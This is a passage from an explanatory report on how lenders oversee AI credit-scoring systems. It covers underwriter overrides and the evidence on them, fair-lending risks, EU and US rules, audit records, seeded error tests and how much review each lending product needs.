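| Jansen and colleagues | Probably little | Lower profits and more defaults than the machine |
| Costello and colleagues, customers with a public profile | Probably little | No clear gain from discretion |
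| Costello and colleagues, obscure customers | Their own dealings with the customer | Fewer late payments |
| Chen and colleagues | Family support, business prospects and the like | More profit where officers used it |

The studies also differ in design. The car lender's underwriters decided whole applications without the model, while the suppliers adjusted a recommendation they could already see. Still, the pattern is clear enough to guide a lender. An underwriter who sees only the model's inputs should rarely overrule it, but one who has a payslip that contradicts the model, or has just spoken to the applicant's employer, has a much better reason to.

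### Overrides and race in US mortgages

Even when overrides make decisions more accurate on average, they may help some groups of applicants more than others. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared human and automated decisions on almost 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders had put each application through an automated system run by a federal housing agency or by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy home loans from lenders. These systems are not allowed to consider race or neighbourhood.

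Lenders disagreed with the system in about 9% of cases. They refused about 7% of the applications it accepted and approved about 40% of those it did not. Because the system accepted most applications, roughly three-quarters of the disagreements were refusals by the lender. Many of these had ordinary causes, such as income the lender could not verify or a home valued below its purchase price.

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Most of the gap disappeared among applicants with the same automated recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. The remaining gap with White applicants was 2 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the system had accepted and to approve White applicants whom it had not.

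Two percentage points would be about 13,500 of the Black applicants in the data, but that probably overstates discrimination. The automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to accept Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data. Since the systems ignored race, they must have used facts the researchers could not see, such as savings. The remaining gap was also close to zero at the least strict lenders. In the 2025 journal version, Bhutta and colleagues concluded that such facts explain at least part of the gap. An influential study from the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points.

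Among the reasons lenders gave, incomplete applications and failed verification accounted for much of the remaining gap. In a separate survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were nearly 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If underwriters help some applicants find the right document and refuse others, their overrides can be unequal even though each one has a valid reason.

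### Underwriter discretion at Earnest

Informal overrides can get a lender into legal trouble. In a 2025 US settlement, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million over allegations about both its models and its underwriters, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Formally, a senior credit officer or a committee had to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but the office alleged that until 2018 underwriters could override the model on their own when approving, refusing or pricing loans. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice for recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors but did not explain how to weigh them. For instance, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.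 Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and a single adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold.

A lender that trains a model on past human decisions may turn its underwriters' habits into automatic rules, so the damage can continue after the underwriters lose their discretion. The office alleged that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from its earlier refinancing business. It would be safer to train models on whether borrowers repaid, or at least to exclude overrides that nobody can explain.

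The settlement allows Earnest to use human judgment but requires training in fair lending law, yearly checks of underwriters' decisions, controls on overrides of scores and prices, and records kept for at least four years. The agreement binds only Earnest, but other lenders could adopt the same controls without waiting for an investigation.

### Pay and altered inputs

An underwriter can change the system's answer without overriding it by changing the data. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated ratings, even though the ratings used only "hard" information, meaning facts such as income that officers enter as figures.

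In an earlier version of the study, Berg and colleagues report that officers ran the same application through the system several times, and did so more often when it helped to move a loan over the cut-off. When the bank changed the cut-off, the pattern changed too. Suppose an application scores 612 with living costs of €1,400, and the cut-off is 620. The officer enters €1,300 and gets 617, then €1,200 and gets 623. The bank records an approval that agrees with the system, and no override. Loans that went through the system more times were more likely to default, which suggests that officers were mostly not correcting honest mistakes.

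The car lender had a similar problem with its rule that high-risk borrowers needed an exception and a higher interest rate to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, human underwriters accepted unusually risky borrowers and charged them less, probably to win business from competing lenders. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

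Changing how loan officers are paid can quickly affect their decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a large bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Their approval rate rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15%, and the likelihood of default by 28%. A lender that pays by volume should expect its underwriters to overrule the AI's refusals more often than the evidence supports.

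### EU banking rules on overrides

EU banking law regulates some overrides. The Capital Requirements Regulation sets how much capital banks must hold against losses and lets some banks calculate this amount with their own models. These banks assign each borrower or loan a risk grade. The grades must also play an essential role in approving credit, so these rules can affect individual applicants.

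Under Article 172, the bank must document when human judgment may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who may approve an override. It must record each override and the person responsible. It must also analyse how the overridden loans performed, both overall and for each person responsible. Because the article covers inputs as well as outputs, changing an applicant's living costs to get a better grade counts as an override.

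Article 174 requires the bank to complement a statistical model with human judgment and oversight. Human reviews must aim to find and limit errors caused by the model's weaknesses. People must take into account relevant information that the model did not consider, and the bank must document how it combines their judgment with the model's result. This fits the field evidence, in which human discretion was useful because it drew on that kind of information.

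These articles leave gaps for a lender that wants to protect applicants. They do not apply to banks that use only the standard capital formulas, or to lenders that aren't banks. The performance analysis also works only for loans the bank made, so it can't identify approvals that an underwriter wrongly changed to refusals. One underwriter's record may also be too small to judge. If an underwriter overturns 60 refusals in a year and six defaults would be normal, nine could easily be due to chance.

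### Permitted reasons

A lender should permit an override only for a reason that a second person could check. A short list might look like this:

| Reason | Evidence | What the underwriter may do |
|---|---|---|
| The system used a wrong fact | A document with the right one | Correct the fact and get a new score |
| The model has no input for a relevant fact | For example, a newly signed permanent contract | Decide on the whole file |
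| The applicant is unlike those in the training data | An input outside the recorded range | Set the score aside and assess the applicant by hand |
| The underwriter has a good or bad feeling | None yet | Look for evidence, and follow the system if there is none |

Overruling the AI is easiest to defend when the underwriter is correcting a factual error, because the underwriter does not have to claim to predict better than the model. If the credit report lists a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, the underwriter removes it and can usually decide the application from the new score. Other reasons for overruling the AI require more judgment. An underwriter who sees a newly signed contract, for example, still has to decide how much it reduces the risk.

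Underwriters should not overrule the model because of a fact it already uses. If the model uses length of employment, for example, an underwriter who refuses an applicant for having a new job is only giving that fact more weight than the model does. Underwriters therefore need a list of the model's inputs, which the lender may have to get from the provider.

The list also needs an "other" option with space for an explanation. At Earnest, employees who refused applicants by hand had to choose from a menu that lacked some of the real reasons, and the Attorney General's Office alleged that they picked inaccurate ones instead. If many underwriters choose "other" and give the same reason, the lender can add that reason to the list or tell underwriters to stop using it.

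### Approval and limits

A second person should approve any override that changes the result, and any corrected input that moves an application across the cut-off. This makes it hard for an underwriter to keep adjusting living costs until an application passes. The software should also keep every trial score, so that the approver sees, for example, 612, 617 and 623 and not just the last one.

Having a second person approve each override need not take long. If underwriters overrule the system in 60 of 500 referred files a month and each approval takes ten minutes, the lender needs ten extra hours of staff time a month. Checking a corrected income against a payslip should take less than ten minutes. Needing approval gives underwriters a small reason to accept the system's answer, but the lender can offset this by also sending the second person some files where the underwriter agreed with the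 system.

Limits on overrides should depend on the reason for the override. A lender might let underwriters use their judgment to approve applicants who score up to 40 points below the cut-off, for loans of up to €15,000, and have a senior colleague decide the rest. Neither limit makes sense when an underwriter is correcting a wrong fact. Anna Schmidt's score was 185 points too low because of somebody else's debt, so with a 40-point limit the mistake would have stood. In the EU, lenders may not make a consumer loan to someone who is unlikely to repay, whatever the reason for the override.

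Overruling the AI's approval needs the same standard of evidence as overruling its refusal. Lenders may be tempted to skip this standard, because an extra refusal looks cautious and nobody sees that the loan would have been repaid. An underwriter who wants to refuse an applicant the AI approved should have to name a fact, such as that the applicant's job ends next month, and a second person should check it.

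Lenders should investigate an unusual number of overrides, but they should not set a fixed quota. If underwriters can overrule the system only 60 times a month, they cannot help the 61st applicant whose payslip it misread. If the override rate doubles from 12% to 24%, the underwriters may have become careless, or the model may have started to make more mistakes.

### Checks for unequal treatment

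The lender should compare how often underwriters override the system for different groups, counting overrides that approve a loan separately from those that refuse one. A combined rate can hide differences in how groups are treated. For example, underwriters might overrule the system in 10% of cases for both men and women, but mostly to approve men and to refuse women.

Suppose the system recommends refusing 400 men and 300 women with similar scores. Underwriters approve 60 of the men, or 15%, and 27 of the women, or 9%. At the men's rate, they would have approved 45 women, 18 more than they did. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. The lender should then read the files to see whether the women lacked evidence or underwriters failed to ask them for it. Comparing how often underwriters ask men and women for extra documents would also help, because a contract can't help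 an applicant if nobody asks for it.

Small lenders will often have too few overrides for a reliable comparison. They can combine several months of data, or they can remove names and other signs of sex and ethnicity from a few files and ask a second underwriter to decide them again.

### Pay that doesn't reward volume

The Mortgage Credit Directive bars lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or proportion of home loan applications they accept. The same principle makes sense for all consumer lending. It should also cover the managers who approve overrides, because a second approval is a weak check if both people earn a bonus from the same loan.

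Paying underwriters only for avoiding defaults would create the opposite problem. An underwriter could keep an excellent default record by refusing every doubtful applicant, because wrong refusals never appear in it. A fixed salary avoids both problems but gives underwriters no particular reason to look hard for errors. A lender that wants to pay bonuses could base them on whether the evidence supported the underwriter's decisions to approve or refuse. Someone outside the sales team would check a random sample of each underwriter's files, including those where the underwriter agreed with the system.

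## Records and tests that show whether oversight works

A lender might have a policy that "a human reviews all decisions". To find out whether this happens and whether it makes any difference, the lender needs records of individual decisions and tests of the people who oversee them. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it could not show what its reviewers had done. Good records would show what reviewers did but not whether the reviews worked, because an underwriter can open every document, spend 20 minutes on a file and still not notice that the income is wrong.

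### Records for a system that decides

The record of an automated decision should let an outsider work out why the applicant got that result and rerun the case. It should include the software versions, the inputs and the rule that determined the result. If something goes wrong, the lender should also record the alert, the response, any suspension and any correction, and link them to the affected applications. Here is an invented record for the misread payslip.

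| Entry | 14–15 March 2028 |
|---|---|
| Application | €12,000 car loan, refused on 14 March at 10:42 |
| Versions | Scoring model 4.2; payslip reader 3.1, installed that morning |
| Inputs | Monthly income of €2,090 from the payslip; the applicant typed €2,900 |
| Rule triggered | Score of 450, below 540: automatic refusal |
| Other checks | Income comparison switched off since 6 March |
| Alert | 15:10: 29% of the day's applications refused, above the limit of 27% |
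| Response | M. Weber held all refusals at 15:22 |
| Suspension | Payslip reader off from 15:40 until 11:15 the next day; K. Novak tested the repair and agreed to the restart |
| Correction | New score of 640 with the right income; loan offered on 15 March at 12:05 |

An auditor can calculate from this record that Weber responded to the alert within 12 minutes and that the applicant waited about 25 hours for the right answer. The auditor should also ask who switched off the income comparison, since it would have sent the file to an underwriter before anyone refused the loan.

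The lender should keep records of the alerts that staff dismissed as well as those they acted on. If staff dismiss 95 of every 100 alerts within a minute, either the alarm is too sensitive or staff aren't investigating the alerts.

According to a summary on Mondaq, guidance on IT risk from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, covers logging, incident response, the secure removal of AI systems, and the deactivation of outdated versions to prevent misuse. A lender could still keep an archived copy of an old version, disconnected from new loan applications, to rerun past decisions.

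### Records for a system that advises

With an advisory system, the lender also has to record what the underwriter thought and did, and in what order. The AI Act does not require system logs to include the underwriter's first view, so the lender has to collect it separately. In this invented example, the applicant's score falls in the range that goes to underwriters.

| Entry | 16 March 2028 |
|---|---|
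| File opened | 09:02 |
| First view | 09:14: approve, because the applicant has signed a permanent contract |
| Advice shown | 09:14, after the first view: score of 580, "refuse", mainly because the job is temporary |
| Evidence opened | Three payslips, the new contract and the bank transactions |
| Final decision | 09:19: approve €12,000 |
| Reason for override | The model has no input for the new contract |
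| Second person | Checked the contract and agreed at 11:30 |

The override looks sensible, but the underwriter never opened the credit report and so would not have noticed somebody else's debt on it. The second person could have seen from the record that the report was never opened.

Lenders need the same record when the underwriter agrees with the system. Suppose underwriters review 500 files in a month, and their first view differs from the advice in 60. They keep their view in 20 and switch to the system's answer in 40. The override rate is 4%, which leaves out the 40 changes of mind. A colleague could reread those 40 files in about 13 hours and judge whether the advice had pointed out something real or the underwriters had simply deferred to it.

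### What an override rate can show

A low override rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are not paying attention. Suppose two lenders each review 1,000 recommendations and overrule 20, all correctly, so both have an override rate of 2%. At the first lender, the system made 25 errors, so the underwriters caught 80% of them and missed five. At the second, it made 100 errors, so the underwriters caught 20% and missed 80.

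The formula from the previous section explains why the rate is ambiguous. With *e* as the system's error rate, *s* as the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* as the share of correct results they spoil,

override rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The lender knows only the left-hand side of the equation, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce the same figure. A high rate is also hard to interpret. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected much of the AI's advice without singling out the bad advice.

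A sudden fall in the rate deserves as much investigation as a sudden rise. A software update may have caused the fall by improving the model, or by hiding the button for opening documents.

### Seeded test cases

A lender can measure *s* directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

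To make a test case, someone outside the lending team takes an old file with reliable documents and removes the applicant's identity. They change one fact the system uses, such as the income, but leave the payslip unchanged. They run the system on the altered data, keep the case only if the recommendation changes, and put it in an underwriter's queue. The software must prevent any decision on the case from triggering a letter, a payment or a new credit check. The underwriter passes only by finding the error, not by overruling the system for an unrelated reason.

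If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 40%, but with only 50 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take about 370 cases. Small tests also make it hard to judge whether a remedy has worked. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 errors after a training course, chance alone would produce a change at least that large nearly a third of the time.

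The lender learns more if it plants several kinds of error. The same 20 catches might break down like this:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The system's income differs from the payslip | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| The credit report includes another person's debt | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| The system ignored a job that ends next month | 15 | 1 (7%) |

These underwriters are fairly good at comparing two numbers but very poor at noticing what the system left out. Asking them to check payslips more carefully would do little to catch the third kind of error, but a required question about when the job ends might help. The set should also include errors that lead to refusals and errors that lead to approvals, because underwriters may be much more alert to one kind than the other.

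The detection rate alone would reward an underwriter who overruled everything, so the lender needs *f* too. It can measure this on files whose results a careful second check has confirmed. If underwriters overrule two of 200 such files, *f* is about 1%. With both figures, the lender can estimate how often the system is wrong in real cases:

*e* = (override rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With an override rate of 5%, this gives an *e* of 0.04/0.39, or about 10%. In a month of 500 files, the system would have made about 51 errors. The underwriters would have corrected about 20 of them, missed about 31, and overturned about five correct results. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, *e* could be between about 8% and 15%, and the uncertainty in *f* widens that range. Even so, an estimate of about 30 missed errors a month is far more useful to a manager than the override rate alone.

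These tests are accurate only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. An obvious fake, such as a monthly income of €29, would make the reviewers look better than they are. Testing can also change how reviewers behave, because people look harder when errors are more common. If 1% of real files contain an error, adding 50 files with planted errors to 1,500 real ones raises that share to about 4%. The extra scrutiny is good for applicants, but the detection rate may fall if the lender stops testing.

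The lender can also use the detection rate to correct the results of its random file checks. With a detection rate of 40%, finding no errors in 300 files puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2.5% instead of 1%.

### Drills for people who watch a deciding system

When a system decides loans itself, nobody reads each file first, so the test has to cover the alarms and the people who respond to them. The lender can send the staff on duty a copy of its monitoring data with a planted fault. In one drill, the data might show refusals rising to 30%. In another, it might show fewer approvals for freelancers but no change in the overall approval rate. The tester records whether anyone noticed, how long it took, and whether that person was able to hold decisions and contact the supplier.

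Passing a few drills proves little, because a team that notices only half of all faults would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time. Drills are better at exposing specific failures, such as a phone number that no longer works or a stop button that only an absent manager is allowed to use.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals about AI risk. When asked where their bank was least prepared, 34% named "kill-switch" protocols, the procedures for stopping a model, and another 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two groups together in its headline, but a bank that is least prepared in an area may still have a procedure for it.

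### Second reviews, review times and differences between underwriters

A second underwriter can review some real files without seeing the first one's decision. High agreement between the two doesn't show that either exercised judgment. If each follows the system in 90% of files and overrides it in a random 10%, they will agree 82% of the time.

Comparing the errors that two underwriters find in the same files gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 25, and ten are on both lists. The first found 40% of the second's errors, which suggests that the first's 30 errors are about 40% of the total, or 75. Together they found 45, so they both missed about 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing some fish and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. The method uses real errors instead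 of planted ones, but it gives too low a total if both people find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

Review times are most useful for finding reviews that were too short to be real, such as a 15-second comparison of three payslips with the system's figures. A long time proves much less, since the underwriter may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can hide short reviews, because an average of 20 minutes could mean one minute for half the files and 39 for the rest. Records of which documents an underwriter opened can also mislead, since underwriters who know that the lender tracks this can open every document without reading it. Lenders should use these figures to choose files for a second review, not as evidence of quality.

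Comparing underwriters is fair only if the software assigns files at random. Otherwise, one person may overrule the system more often because they get all the freelancers' applications. Suppose two underwriters each get 150 random files, and one overrules the system 18 times and the other six. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so they probably do work differently. To find out which of them is right, someone has to reread the overrides, along with some files where each agreed with the system.

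### Monitoring staff fairly

These records are also surveillance of employees. The GDPR protects underwriters' personal data as well as applicants', so the lender needs a lawful reason to collect it and should collect only what is necessary. Consent rarely provides that reason, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. In Germany, works councils, which represent staff, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance.

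The AI Act adds limits if the lender uses AI to monitor its underwriters. It classes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and it bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A lender that bought software to score how attentive its underwriters are would therefore have a second high-risk system to oversee.

Most of the useful evidence comes from the loan software, which can log when someone opened a document or changed a decision. Webcams, screenshots and keystroke counts would be much more intrusive and add little. The lender could delete the detailed timings after a few months and keep the decision record longer.

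Planting fake files involves some deception. The lender can reduce it by telling underwriters that test cases exist and how it uses the results, without identifying the files. It should use the results first to fix screens, instructions and caseloads. The results are too uncertain to justify punishing anyone. An underwriter who catches four of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 17% to 69%. If a poor result costs underwriters their bonus, they will also have a reason to warn each other about the test files.

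### Who checks the checkers

Banks usually divide risk control into three "lines of defence". The first is the business itself, which here means the lending department and the people who run the model. The second is risk management and compliance, and the third is internal audit.

Someone in the second line who did not build the model should validate it by testing whether it works as intended and finding its limits. For an advisory system, that person should test the software and the underwriters together. They should choose the planted errors, hide the list from the lending department and calculate the detection rate. If the lending department ran the test itself, it could choose easy errors or count doubtful catches as successes.

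Internal auditors should check that the validator did this work properly, but they need not repeat all of it. They could, for instance, recount the results from the original files. They could also pick 25 refusals at random, ask for the full record of each and see whether the lender can reproduce the decision. If it can do so for only 15, the record-keeping policy is not working.

The board decides whether to pay for improvements, so it needs the detection rate for each kind of error, the share of correct results that reviewers wrongly changed, the results of drills and any unresolved faults. It should also decide in advance what to do if the detection rate falls below a set level, such as reducing caseloads. If it waits until the rate is already low, at 40% for example, it will probably hear plausible reasons to accept that rate.

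Each control also needs an owner. Machado said ECB supervisors still find responsibility for AI split among IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, with no clear framework for who is accountable. In the invented payslip case, IT might have switched off the income comparison because it slowed the website, while the risk department assumed it was still running.

### Effective challenge in US guidance

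The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. For example, a validator might have the expertise and independence to discover that underwriters miss 60% of planted errors, but lack the standing and influence to get their caseload reduced.

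The idea comes from guidance known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework, so many internal policies probably still cite it. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

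The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation and internal audit, but it is a weak basis for demanding evidence of human oversight. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Unlike the 2011 version, it sets out no role for the board of directors.

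Its definitions also leave out much of what can go wrong with a loan. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which describes a bank's losses on wrong approvals much better than an applicant's loss from a wrong refusal. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules, so it would probably not have covered the Australian overdraft calculator that ignored customers' housing costs. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that summarises a file for an underwriter.

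The OCC (2026) addressed part of that last gap in November with a framework for its examiners, which covers credit decisions among other uses. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for both ordinary and very advanced AI systems. One of its six parts, "assurance", covers evidence that controls still work, including testing, documentation and internal audit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene in practice. According to the law firm, the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

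In a bulletin about a rule of 27 August 2026, the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, told examiners and banks to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. That makes sense for documents that merely repeat that a human reviews everything. But a bank needs documents to show that its reviewers catch errors, and it may need them to answer a discrimination claim, as Earnest's settlement suggests.

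### What supervisors have found

European supervisors have published more about how banks organise AI governance than about whether it works. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops were extending their existing risk controls to cover AI, and some let senior staff veto a use of AI. About half had dedicated AI policies or committees, according to Singh and colleagues. The ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how well these arrangements worked.

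The workshops revealed that few banks had automated validation tools or explicit fallback procedures for AI failures, although it is unclear whether this finding covers credit scoring as well as fraud detection. Only a few were effectively applying their data management standards to AI, which matters because errors such as a misread payslip enter the data before the model uses it. Singh and colleagues also wrote that oversight by the second and third lines of defence may need further development, but they warned against generalising from so small a sample.

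The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November, reports that 85% of the banks it supervises use generative AI. The ECB asked all of them to submit plans by the end of October for dealing with risks from the most advanced AI models. It raised those risks in connection with cyberattacks, so the plans may contain little about loan decisions.

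BaFin has only begun its work under the AI Act. *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks' AI Use* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Jens Obermöller, BaFin's director-general for technology risks, said in July that it would examine only a sample of the AI applications that many financial firms use. For now it is checking transparency, banned practices and staff training, and it will turn to high-risk systems in December 2027. Obermöller called the task "monitoring" rather than "supervision", in remarks that Retail Banker International also quoted. A German lender should therefore not count on BaFin to discover that its underwriters miss errors.

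Neither the ECB nor BaFin appears to have published a figure for the share of an AI system's errors that bank staff catch. A lender that finds its staff catch 40% of errors can compare that with its own earlier results, but not yet with those of other banks.

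## How much oversight each lending use needs

Underwriters have limited time, so a lender has to decide which of its AI systems need close attention and which need only occasional checks. The AI Act's high-risk category is too broad to guide this decision, because the European Commission's draft guidelines include ordinary card limits, personal loans and mortgages in it. The Act requires oversight "commensurate" with the risk, but the lender has to work out how much each product needs.

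### What should make oversight deeper

A lender should oversee a system more closely if it acts with little human involvement, affects many people, or makes decisions that do serious harm and are hard to reverse. It should also do so if errors tend to stay hidden, or if the model or the group of applicants is new. Most of these factors fit into a rough estimate of the harm a fault does before the lender stops it:

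harm = wrong results per day × share that people miss × lasting harm per mistake × days until someone finds the fault

A fault that affects 1% of decisions produces ten wrong results a day in a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, but one every ten days in a system that makes ten a day. If the system decides alone, people miss all of these errors at first. If underwriters review each case, the share they miss depends on how good they are at catching errors.

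Lasting harm is the harm that remains after the lender corrects a mistake. A bank that wrongly cuts a card limit can restore it the next morning, but that doesn't help a customer whose card a hotel has already declined. If the bank wrongly raises a limit, it can't undo the mistake once the customer has spent the money. When a lender wrongly refuses a mortgage, the house may go to another buyer before the lender corrects the decision.

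Lenders need to look harder for hidden errors, such as a misread payslip, than for visible ones, such as a mistaken cut in a card limit, because customers rarely complain about mistakes they can't see.

Faults are more likely when the model or the group of applicants is new, and the lender has no record of how the system tends to fail. A lender that starts lending to self-employed people could send all of their applications to underwriters at first. If the underwriters were good at spotting errors and found none by the system in 300 consecutive files, the lender could start to automate some of those decisions.

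The estimate treats 400 people who each lose €50 as equivalent to one person who loses €20,000. Many people would disagree, especially if that one person loses a home. A lender should therefore set a minimum level of review for decisions that can do severe harm, however few people they affect.

### Why autonomy alone is a poor guide

An advisory system can affect lending decisions as much as a system that makes them itself if underwriters nearly always follow its advice. It may then need equally close oversight, even though an underwriter can check each recommendation first.

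Suppose an advisory system makes 50 errors in 1,000 files. Underwriters accept 98% of its recommendations and reject the other 20, only five of which were wrong. The remaining 45 errors reach applicants, and the underwriters add 15 of their own by rejecting correct recommendations. The lender pays for 1,000 reviews and ends up with 60 errors, ten more than if the system had decided alone.

Underwriters may accept most of a system's advice because they already agree with it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the system is making the decisions. In the earlier example of 500 files, records of the underwriters' first views showed that the advice had changed 8% of the results. A lender without such records should add the controls it would use for a system that decides loans, such as random samples and alarms, until it knows how often the advice changes the result.

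Autonomy can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Software that can approve overdrafts of up to €300 but can't refuse any is fully autonomous, yet it can do only limited damage to each customer. A credit bureau's scoring software makes no lending decisions, but a coding fault at Equifax lowered the scores of hundreds of thousands of people.

### Deciding and advisory systems compared

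| | Deciding system | Advisory system |
|---|---|---|
| Where people act | On the rules before launch, then on overall results, samples and contested cases | On each case, before the applicant gets an answer |
| Typical failure | One fault repeats in thousands of decisions | An underwriter accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice |
| Main control | Limits, input checks, random samples and the power to stop the system | Evidence the model didn't use, time to read it and authority to overrule |
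| Staff needed | A few people who understand the data and the model, plus underwriters for samples and referrals | Enough trained underwriters to read every file |
| Proof required | Staff notice planted faults, stop the system and correct past decisions | Underwriters catch planted errors and leave correct results alone |

Overseeing AI that decides on loans takes different skills from overseeing AI that advises on them. An analyst who can spot an unusual rise in refusals may not know how to read a freelancer's tax return. A good underwriter may not know how to interpret a drift statistic, so a lender that automates its loan decisions can't simply make its former underwriters responsible for monitoring the model.

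Many lenders need both columns for a single product. If software decides the clear cases and underwriters decide the borderline ones, the lender has to monitor the automatic decisions as a group and test whether the underwriters make their own judgments.

### One lender with three products

A hypothetical lender sets card limits automatically, automates personal loan decisions except in borderline cases, and has underwriters decide mortgages with a system's advice. All three products use the same faulty document reader, which changes 1% of results. The table uses invented figures and assumes that underwriters catch 70% of the errors in the files they see.

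| | Card limits | Personal loans | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a month | 30,000 | 6,000 | 300 |
| Decisions an underwriter sees | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| Wrong results before review | 300 | 60 | 3 |
| Lasting harm per mistake | €50 | €1,000 | €20,000 |
| Total harm before review | €15,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Total harm after review | €15,000 | €56,000 | €18,000 |

Review leaves the most harm in personal loans, although card limits are more automated and each mortgage mistake is far more serious. Underwriters see only a tenth of personal loan applications, so they catch about four of the 60 errors.

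The lender should therefore improve its oversight of personal loans first. It could compare the income each applicant typed with the income the software read, and send any large difference to an underwriter. If 2% of applications triggered this rule, the underwriters would have 120 more files a month, or 40 hours of work at 20 minutes each. If the rule flagged every misread income and underwriters caught 70% of them, the remaining harm would fall from €56,000 to €18,000. Spending the same 40 hours on mortgages could prevent at most €18,000 of harm.

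The lender should also check 300 random automatic refusals a month, which takes 100 hours. Including these checks and the 200 hours that underwriters spend on borderline cases, oversight of personal loans takes 340 hours a month, or a little over two full-time underwriters.

Nobody can read 30,000 card decisions, but with that many, statistical monitoring would detect a small shift in average limits within days. The lender could also require a person to approve any single increase above €500. Checking a random sample of 300 increases and 300 cuts each month would take 100 hours at ten minutes each. Checking the increases matters more, because customers rarely complain about them.

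Mortgages, by contrast, involve too few cases for statistics to reveal much. Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants in a month are freelancers, and the lender normally approves 18 of them. Approvals would fall to 14 or fewer by chance in about one month in ten, so one bad month is weak evidence of a problem. The lender has to rely on reading files carefully. If each file takes three hours and a second underwriter spends an hour on each of 60 refusals, mortgages need 960 hours of review a month. Planting ten errors a month would give the lender 120 test cases in a year, enough to measure a 70% detection rate to within about eight percentage points.

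Mortgages would then take up 69% of the 1,400 hours but make up less than 1% of the decisions. Most of that time is ordinary underwriting, which the lender would pay for anyway if it wanted people to decide.

These priorities depend on the harm figures, which are hard to estimate. If wrongly raised card limits pushed enough customers into debt, the average card mistake might cost €200 instead of €50. The total for cards would then be €60,000, slightly more than for personal loans. A lender should try several plausible figures before assigning staff, and revise them as it learns how much its mistakes cost people from complaints and arrears.

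### A person in every consequential decision

Some people think a person should take part in every decision this important. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes such rules for public bodies. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State requires meaningful human review when public agencies use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions.

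This position is most convincing for people whose circumstances the model's designers didn't foresee. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while in hospital and has paid on time ever since. A model without an input for illness will treat those like any other missed payments, while an underwriter can ask what happened and look at a letter from the hospital. Another argument, from dignity, would hold even if the model were always right. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

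A rule that requires a person to review decisions doesn't ensure that the person has enough time to do it. Reviewing all 30,000 card decisions for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 full-time employees. A lender would probably cut the reviews to a few seconds to avoid that expense. Even underwriters with enough time may not improve the results. At the large US car lender, automated loans earned more and defaulted less than those its underwriters made.

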